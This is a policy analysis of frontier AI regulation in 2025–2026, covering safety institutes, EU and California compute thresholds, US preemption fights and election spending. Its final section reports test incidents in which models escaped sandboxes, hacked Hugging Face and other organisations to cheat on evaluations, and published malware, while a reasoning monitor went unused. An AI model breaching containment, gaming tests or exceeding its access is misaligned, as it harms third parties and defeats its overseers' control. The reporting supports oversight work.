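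Britain had no comparable law, but it had experienced testers and years of dealings with Anthropic. That relationship had so far secured more access than the EU statute. The Commission's power to compel access was still weeks away. The approaching date may have encouraged Anthropic to agree, though the company could have had other reasons.

One reasonable conclusion from the institutes' record is that governments built real technical capacity from almost nothing. Within two years, Britain had a team that could test the world's best models, find weaknesses in all of them and measure changes that few officials could have measured in 2023. Few regulators have learned a new technology so quickly, and companies kept giving the institutes access even though no law required it.

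The other conclusion is that governments have gained expertise but not authority. AISI wrote in October 2026 that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers", and that it hoped to help establish good practice that might later inform formal standards. That autumn, the US vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). If a company stopped cooperating, neither institute could make it hand over a model.

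Both conclusions are correct because they concern different conditions for keeping pace. Britain has staff and access to the models, but no rule to enforce. The EU has a rule and the power to enforce it, but its AI Office is still hiring the staff to do so. The American centre has agreements with more companies than before, but its budget is small and its mission has changed with the administration.

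### Whether a test has ever changed a release

Showing that an institute changed a release would require evidence that the company received a finding before the release and then delayed the model, restricted it or added a safeguard, along with some reason to think it would not have done so anyway. The clearest case would be a company that wanted to release a model, heard from an institute that it was dangerous, and publicly held it back.

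No public case meets that standard. There is better evidence that testing has improved products. OpenAI has described security improvements that came out of its voluntary work with both institutes, which included joint attempts to defeat its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI benefits from looking cooperative, but it has little reason to invent flaws in its own products. Its account is good evidence that the institutes find things the developer missed, though it does little to show that they could stop a release the developer wanted.

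OpenAI's 2024 safety report on o1 mentions the institutes' tests but leaves out their results (OpenAI), and the institutes' 2024 reports do not describe what either company did in response.

In June 2026, the US government temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls the episode chaotic. The ban shows that the government can interfere with a release, but not that a test result prompted it to do so.

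Secrecy may hide some successes. If AISI privately persuaded a company to wait two weeks and fix a safeguard, neither would have to tell anyone. The institutes could show whether this happens by publishing, a few months after each release, what they had recommended and whether the company did it, without the technical details that might help an attacker.

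## Whether the rules move as fast as the technology

Even a law made quickly by the usual standards can come late for AI, because the models change so much while legislators and officials work on it. Measured by elapsed time alone, Europe and California acted fairly quickly.

### Delay by the calendar

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began 32 months later, and the AI Office's enforcement powers began 44 months after the release. The office first used those powers three weeks later. In California, SB 53 took effect about 23 months after SB 1047 was introduced in February 2024.

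| Law | Technology reaches the public | Formal proposal | Duties begin | From technology to duties | From proposal to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car safety standards | October 1908 (Ford Model T) | March 1966 | January 1968 | 59 years | 22 months |
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR) | April 1993 (the open web) | January 2012 | May 2018 | 25 years | 76 months |
| EU Digital Services Act, largest platforms | February 2004 (Facebook) | December 2020 | August 2023 | 19½ years | 32 months |
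| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | April 2021 | August 2025 | 32 months | 51 months |
| California SB 53 | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | February 2024 (as SB 1047) | January 2026 | 37 months | 23 months |

By these standards, AI was not regulated late. Once Congress had a car safety bill, it moved about as fast as California did on AI, but about 1.5 million Americans had died on the roads before Congress started. The GDPR comparison is a little unfair to Europe, which had had a weaker data protection law since 1995, but replacing that law still took more than six years.

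Counting from ChatGPT's release makes the AI laws look faster than they were, since ChatGPT was not the first capable language model. Counting from June 2020, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers, the EU's duties took about 62 months to apply. That is still far faster than anyone regulated social media.

The EU's AI Act entered into force 20 months after ChatGPT's release. The other 24 of the EU's 44 months were preparation time that legislators had written into the law, not the result of deadlock. In California, the veto of SB 1047 accounts for much of the delay, since the bill would ordinarily have taken effect in January 2025, a year before SB 53 did.

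Penalties may take much longer. The French data protection authority fined Google €50 million eight months after GDPR began to apply, while the first fine under the Digital Services Act took 27 months. A similar wait after August 2026 would put the AI Office's first fine between April 2027 and November 2028. The later date is almost six years after ChatGPT's release.

Four years after ChatGPT's release, neither Britain nor the US Congress had passed a comparable law on frontier models. A House of Commons committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps, and concluded that the most capable models "are advancing faster than our ability to manage the risks" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

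### How far the models moved

One way to compare AI progress with a law's delay is to measure the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model that succeeds on half of the tasks that take people an hour has a "time horizon" of one hour.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, connected this measure to a much larger collection of results. They took 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and gave each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* on a single scale. The expected score depends on the gap between them:

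score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method lets researchers compare models that have no benchmarks in common, and its capability scores predict METR's time horizons fairly well.

GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Under the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, those scores correspond to time horizons of roughly four minutes and three hours, a 48-fold increase. GPT-4 was the leading model when European negotiators agreed on the duties in December 2023. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after those duties began to apply.

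METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled about every seven months, while the trend Ho and colleagues found for the leading models implies a doubling about every five. The table applies both rates to the intervals above.

| Interval | Months | Growth in task length, doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's introduction to SB 53's taking effect | 23 | 10 times | 24 times |
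| ChatGPT to the EU's duties | 32 | 24 times | 84 times |
| ChatGPT to the EU's enforcement powers | 44 | 78 times | 446 times |
| A law that took as long as GDPR | 76 | 1,900 times | 38,000 times |

The faster rate probably fits recent years better. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that in 2024 the best score on its capability index, which uses the same method, began growing almost twice as fast. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

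Progress on individual tests can be even faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. In November the foundation verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, using software adapted to OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The Omnibus amendments, the EU's quickest piece of AI legislation, took about as long as the rise from under 1% to 100%.

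### What the measures leave out

A time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time. That success rate is good enough for a hacker, who can try again, but useless for a pilot. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a forum post, points out that METR's short tasks tend to be easy, such as a web search, while its long ones demand specialist knowledge of machine learning. Part of the growth in time horizons therefore comes from better coding skill, and a model with a three-hour horizon in software may not have one in accounting.

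Benchmarks also stop measuring progress once models approach the highest achievable score. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later. Scores then stalled because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. Anyone who tracked AI through MMLU alone would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped by 2025. Combining many tests reduces this problem, but Ho and colleagues concede that no single number fully describes what a model can do. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involved images.

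More importantly, none of these measures captures harm, because none records how many people use a model, what they use it for or how well its targets defend themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every number above and still say that institutions had time to adapt.

How far a 48-fold increase in task length puts a law out of date depends on what the law contains. The EU's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies to GPT-5 as well as it would have applied to GPT-4. Fixed numbers go out of date sooner when progress is fast, and the most important of these is the compute threshold.

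### The arithmetic of a compute threshold

The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations and California's is 10^26, but developers keep getting the same ability from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^26 ÷ *g*^*t* in *t* years.

Ho and colleagues estimate that *g* is about six. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) quotes an older estimate of about three.

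| Time after the first such model | Operations needed, threefold yearly gains | Operations needed, sixfold yearly gains |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The EU's training-compute threshold is a tenth of California's. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, a developer could match a model that had just reached California's threshold about 15 months later while staying below the EU's. At threefold a year, it would take about 25 months.

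The later rows are less reliable than the earlier ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, a technique makes training four times more efficient at 10^25 operations but only 1.1 times more efficient at 10^20. So someone trying to reproduce a large model with far less computation may not get the full benefit of methods measured at the frontier.

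Cheaper hardware causes the opposite problem. As the price of computation falls each year, more companies can afford to train models that cross a fixed threshold, including models that are no longer remarkable. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns of this "scope creep". The same threshold can include too many mediocre models and still miss a more dangerous one that is efficient.

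Which error matters more depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold for an absolute danger, such as the ability to help a novice make a weapon, should fall every year as that ability takes less computing power to achieve, while one meant to pick out the most advanced models should rise as developers train bigger ones. Both laws lean towards the second purpose. California must review each year whether its definition covers models "at the frontier", and the EU compares a model's capabilities with those of the most advanced ones. A model that equals the best of two years earlier may therefore fall outside the rules by design, even though legislators had thought that level of ability dangerous enough to regulate.

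### What falls under the threshold

The most advanced models have needed less computation than outsiders assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their computation had typically been too high.

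SB 53 may still apply to Anthropic, because the law counts more than the computing power used in a model's original training run. According to the text on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the count also includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, now takes up a substantial share of training, and a count of the original run alone would leave it out.

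This probably changes little for Claude. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic has clarified that its figures already include this later training. But if Anthropic made one model by modifying another, California would count the computation used for both the earlier model and the modifications. Kaplan's figures may not follow that rule.

SB 53 regulates developers as well as models. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a single model above the threshold. Kaplan was describing most models, not all, and a reply to backslashN's post noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could therefore have used more compute. If either did, the law would cover the whole company, and Anthropic has acted as though it does.

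That still leaves a gap, because some duties apply to particular models. According to the National Law Review, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations doesn't count as a frontier model, so Anthropic could release it without the report SB 53 requires, even if it was better at hacking than a larger model that needs one.

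The EU's lower threshold covers more models. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations is below California's threshold but has six times the computation of the EU's. The EU also counts computation cumulatively, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

A newcomer could fall outside the rules more completely than Anthropic. Suppose a company with $600 million in revenue trained only one model, using 3 × 10^25 operations, and that model matched the previous year's best. California would not count the company as a frontier developer, whatever its revenue, but the EU would presume that the model posed systemic risk. If the company got the same result a year later with 5 × 10^24 operations, the EU's presumption would not apply either, and the Commission would have to notice the model and act.

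### Who can change the number

The European Commission can act in two ways without a new law. It can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the member states object. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel, based on factors such as test results and the number of users.

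Legislators foresaw this problem and provided good tools for it. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used either, and the threshold remains at the 10^25 that negotiators chose three years earlier. That may be reasonable, because 10^25 still covers many leading models. But designation depends on people who can recognise a dangerous model from its behaviour, and the AI Office is short of staff.

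California's mechanism is weaker. According to Legiplex's summary, SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update the definition by regulation, with a board's approval, by 1 January 2027 and every year after. SB 53 instead requires the Department of Technology to send the legislature a report with recommendations by the same date. In August 2026, a state register of such reports, State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none as filed.

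The first report is due 15 months after Newsom signed SB 53. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the ability that took 10^26 operations at signing would by then take only about 1.1 × 10^25. If the legislature passed a new definition in 2027, it would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, when the figure would be about 1.8 × 10^24. Even if efficiency only triples each year, the threshold would by then be about twelve times too high to keep covering the same level of ability.

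The department stopped accepting public comments on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan published his statement. It could still consider the statement, but had less than a month left to do so. Among other things, the department has to consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. Kaplan's remark that public estimates were too high is strong evidence that they often cannot when coverage depends on compute.

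Lowering the threshold has drawbacks too. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 to a proposed cutoff of 10^25 operations. He put leading models at about 10^27 and said that a threshold a hundred times lower would burden small developers and help their richer rivals (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). Kaplan's figures, published four days later, suggest that most Claude models are much closer to the proposed cutoff. The worry about small companies is fair, but a revenue test like the one in SB 53 can address most of it.

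### Measuring something other than compute

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies set common limits using pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower figure is better. Unlike a count of operations, it falls when algorithms improve. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but warned of drawbacks to limits based on loss. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its model far more capable. Regulators would also need the company's help to measure it.

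Another option is to regulate the company instead of the individual models that exceed a threshold. Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in 2025. A law might apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research and cover everything the company does, including models it never releases. Spending changes less abruptly than efficiency, and an accountant can check it.

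A company-wide rule would have closed the gap that lets a smaller Claude model go without a transparency report. It also suits risks that arise during development, which may not come from any single finished model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes company-wide figures, including how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic publishes these figures voluntarily, but a law could require them from every large developer.

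SB 53 already combines its compute threshold with a revenue test. Revenue is a poor choice because a laboratory with billions from investors but no product to sell has no revenue. California's government went further in November 2026 by recommending baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing during training as well as before release (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Covering every company would remove the need for a perfect threshold, but it would also raise Sacks's objection again, since a five-person start-up cannot meet the same standards as OpenAI.

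Like compute tests, spending tests become outdated as efficiency improves, because a company that spends too little to qualify will eventually be able to build what only the largest laboratories can build now. Legislators could go longer without revising a company-based rule than a compute-based one, but someone would still need the power to add a small company with an unusually dangerous model. The European Commission can already bring individual models under the EU's rules in this way, but no California agency has a comparable power.

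## Whether higher governments cancel the rules: the US fight over state AI laws

State legislators who want to close such gaps also have to consider the federal government, which from 2025 tried several times to override state AI laws, at first without proposing any rules to replace them.

### The repeal and the moratorium

The first rule to be cancelled was a federal one, Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version with quarterly reports but never finished it.

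Revoking the previous president's order removed the main federal duty on frontier developers, so a later override of state laws would have left those developers with hardly any rules written for them. The revocation wasn't preemption, because both presidents acted at the same level of government.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws on AI models for ten years. The bill set no federal safety duties for developers. If the House's version had become law, California could not have enforced SB 53 until 2035.

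In the Senate, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition of receiving broadband money so that it would fit the rules for budget bills. His fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with him, then withdrew her support and proposed removing the ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July. Cruz and other supporters of preemption voted with the majority once they had lost, so opposition to the idea was weaker than the margin suggests.

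Republican leaders in the House tried again late in the year to include preemption in the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. They had given up by early December, and Trump acted without Congress.

### What the December 2025 order can do

A president cannot void a state law by executive order. State law can be overridden by the Constitution, by federal statutes and treaties, and by regulations that agencies make under authority from Congress. An executive order mainly tells federal officials what to do. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, has made this argument against each of the administration's moves.

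Trump's order of 11 December therefore works indirectly. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives officials these tasks:

1. The attorney general forms a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
2. The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws and refers some of them to the task force.
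3. Commerce makes states with listed laws ineligible for leftover federal broadband money, and other agencies consider similar conditions on their own grants.
4. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, explains when federal law overrides state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.
5. The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state ones.
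6. The president's advisers draft a bill for Congress.

Several of these measures depend on the Commerce Department's list. The broadband penalty applies only to states with listed laws, and the communications regulator's deadline starts only when Commerce publishes the list.

A lawsuit against a state law succeeds only if a judge accepts the legal argument. The order suggests several arguments, including that a state law burdens interstate commerce or violates the First Amendment by making companies disclose information. Of these, the disclosure argument could most easily apply to SB 53.

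A state can also turn down the money and keep its law. Agencies cannot attach whatever conditions they like to funds that Congress set aside for broadband, and the order applies the penalty only as far as federal law allows. For other grants, a state could keep its law but sign a binding promise not to enforce it while it receives the money, so the law would protect nobody during that time.

Only the last task could lead to a general override, since Congress, unlike the president, has the power to override state laws. But Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most data centre infrastructure, or states' own use of AI.

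### What the tools achieved

The administration missed several of its own deadlines. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in late April that the Commerce list, the broadband conditions and the FTC's statement, all due on 11 March, were unfinished or unannounced.

| Tool | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | 10 January 2026 | Set up on 9 January; the Justice Department joined a suit against Colorado in April and backed one against Minnesota in August |
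| List of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Still unpublished in late April |
| Conditions on broadband money | 11 March 2026 | States still waiting for full guidance at the end of September |
| FTC statement | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July; still a proposal in late November |
| Recommendation to Congress | No date | White House published a framework on 20 March; no statute followed |

About $21 billion of broadband money was at stake, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). An average state's share was roughly $400 million, a lot to risk over one AI law. But the delay in issuing guidance weakened the threat, because a governor could not tell which laws would cost the state its share. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that on 30 September states still did not know how they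 could use all of the money.

The FTC's theory is narrow. Under this theory, if a state required a company to adjust a hiring model's accurate scores because they disadvantaged a protected group, the state would be making the company deceive its customers, which federal law forbids. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the commission is right, its theory would not obviously apply to SB 53, since publishing a safety framework does not change a model's answers.

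In August the Justice Department supported xAI in a suit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) describes the filing as a statement of interest, which the government uses to give a court its views. The EU had just banned similar tools. The federal campaign therefore extended well beyond frontier safety to an area where many voters would want more regulation.

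### Why Colorado replaced its law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act is the best candidate for a state law that federal pressure removed. It required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. It was the only state law that Trump's December order singled out.

xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on 24 April. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because companies had to prevent unintended differences between groups but could discriminate to promote diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* calls this apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based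 mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law had lost "many important safety and testing requirements".

Colorado was already retreating from its law before the federal government acted, although the timing makes the federal role look decisive. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the law in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it once, to June 2026. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that a reform bill was days away when the Justice Department stepped in. The lawsuits may have hurried the legislature or weakened the final version, but they can't have started the effort to change the law, because xAI sued partly because it feared that effort would fail before June.

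The episode was also a poor test of federal power over frontier rules. The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution, not that federal law displaced it. A victory would have threatened other discrimination laws but had little effect on SB 53, whose duties concern catastrophic risk and treat no group of people differently. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that the FTC's July proposal mainly targeted Colorado's law after the state had already repealed it.

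SB 53 does not appear to have faced a court challenge. Broadband Breakfast's late-November review of the federal campaign mentions none and still describes a first court ruling on the administration's theories as something to watch for.

### From a ban to a trade

Unlike the moratorium, the main proposals in Congress in 2026 combined preemption with federal duties. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. It would also have required large developers to have safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

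Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, called preempting the states a "generational mistake". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its broad preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

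The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. Despite the word "new", the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names existing laws as the intended targets, namely SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws.

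In most respects, the FRONTIER Act is stricter than the law it would displace in California.

| Subject | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | Developers choose their own precautions | Frameworks must meet federal minimum requirements |
| Audits | None | Yearly for large developers; continuous outside assessment for the very largest |
| Stopping a model | No power | Commerce Secretary can suspend development, release or internal use if catastrophic risk is imminent |
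| Fines | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| Enforcement | California's attorney general | US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in |

A company that left one violation uncorrected for 30 days would face a maximum penalty of $1 million under SB 53 and $30 million under the federal bill. The federal bill also includes the audits that California's legislators dropped. Judged by its contents, the bill looks like a comparable replacement for the law it would displace.

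The bill's timing is a bigger problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill would block state laws immediately, while the market for outside assessors would take years to develop. The bill also dropped the June draft's three-year limit, so the preemption would be permanent.

The bill also handles thresholds badly. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in SB 53. According to the sponsors' summary, the new federal official could raise that number, but the summary mentions no power to lower it. That is the wrong direction, because more efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given capability. Meanwhile, states could no longer apply their own rules on these subjects to models below the threshold. The bill sensibly classifies frontier developers by AI spending as well as revenue, but only if they first cross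 the compute threshold.

In September, Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting a Senate bill with stronger requirements. It would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models, though companies could challenge a block in federal court. It would also override state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) based this account on a Reuters report because the bill's text was not public. Cruz had led the Senate's 2025 attempt to stop state regulation without a federal substitute. Fourteen months later, he was negotiating a national requirement close to SB 1047's duty of care.

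A bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general also asked Congress that month to set up a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November 2026. On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary that called for "floor preemption", which would leave state laws in force where they are more protective than the federal law. This is close to the safeguard critics of the June draft had wanted, and it would make a federal law much less of a threat to California's laws.

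A federal floor, which lets states keep rules that are "more protective", can be hard to apply. Suppose the federal rule gave companies 72 hours to report any of ten kinds of incident, and a state gave them 24 hours but covered only six. The state's rule would be stricter on speed but weaker on coverage, and somebody would have to decide whether it was more protective overall. The industry still wants a single rulebook, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes it as having lost preemption fights in the Senate and in Connecticut.

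The new majority makes it very unlikely that Congress will override state AI laws before 2029 without giving something in return. It does not guarantee a federal standard, since Trump can veto one and few bills attract the two-thirds majorities needed to overrule him. The FRONTIER Act will also lapse when the old Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is now possible.

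### What the election money bought

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on these elections through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wanted light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another major donor. A rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards and had significant backing from Anthropic.

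AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats in Congress, according to a tracker quoted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A large share went to one Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain a clear supporter of its policy.

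Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed election records and put the two networks' spending on that race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which was still 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. They became much more cautious afterwards. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. Their most expensive effort in a contested general election race also failed. Two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, and she lost.

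This is good evidence that part of the industry tried to weaken regulation. Removing state rules without an equally strong substitute would be corrosive capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, and Leading the Future openly wanted an override. But Carpenter and Moss's test also requires policy to have moved towards the industry's interest, and on preemption Congress moved the other way. The side that wanted stricter rules also depended heavily on an AI company, and it spent almost twice as much as its opponents on the New York race, so the dispute was not simply between industry and the public.

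The spending may still have had an effect that election results do not capture. A state legislator considering a bill like the RAISE Act now knows that it could attract $8 million of opposition in a later campaign. Some will decide not to introduce such a bill for that reason, and nobody will be able to count how many bills were abandoned this way.

### Whether states held back

By early December 2026, preemption had not cancelled any state rule on frontier models. SB 53 was in force. Governor Hochul signed New York's law later in the month that Trump issued his order, and Illinois legislators passed theirs the following spring. If the order was meant to stop states from regulating frontier AI, it failed in at least two large states within six months.

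It is harder to tell whether the threat weakened these laws. New York moved its law closer to California's, and Illinois passed a similar one. A governor who expects a federal challenge has good reason to copy a law that companies already follow, because matching laws undercut the complaint that companies face 50 different rulebooks. But legislators also copy one another when there is no threat, and companies had been lobbying against the stricter version of New York's law.

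California's record also suggests that fear of Washington was not the main reason states weakened their AI rules. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, when Biden was still president. The legislature removed the audits from SB 53 two months after the Senate had rejected the moratorium, and the committee cited opposition to the bill. In November 2026, with the December order still in effect, Newsom proposed stricter rules than the ones he had signed.

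The claim that the federal government cancelled state AI rules therefore describes what it attempted much better than what it achieved. The best evidence for the claim is Colorado, which dropped duties on developers while the Justice Department was opposing it in court, but those duties concerned discrimination and were already at risk. For frontier models, the greater harm so far may be the time Congress spent arguing over whether to stop the states from regulating. Nearly two years after Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty, Congress had passed nothing to replace it.

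## Whether institutions learn from incidents: the rules' first test in 2026

Optimists and pessimists about ordinary governance both expect the first rules on a new technology to have gaps. Optimists expect institutions to notice when a gap allows harm and to tighten the rules, while pessimists expect the rules to miss the harm and the response to come late or fade once news coverage ends. In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems, and both sides could check their expectations against what followed.

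### What happened during the tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the models got out of an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack the company. They were cheating on tasks they could not solve. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. The model most responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

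Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, without knowing whose model it was, and later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and its staff made the connection the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) publicly called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident".

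OpenAI could have caught the problem much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent break the rules by reaching the internet. In early July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, security staff closed some of the holes, but the people in charge did not know the significance of what the team had seen. Testing resumed, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The company later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

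Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest was in April. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, they did. In one case a model put malicious software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

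Meta and Google made similar disclosures. Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had guessed credentials to enter three companies' systems during a security test (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes another OpenAI case, in which agents hijacked a German website in May.

| Developer | What its models entered | How the public found out |
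|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dozens of Hugging Face servers | Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July; OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible |
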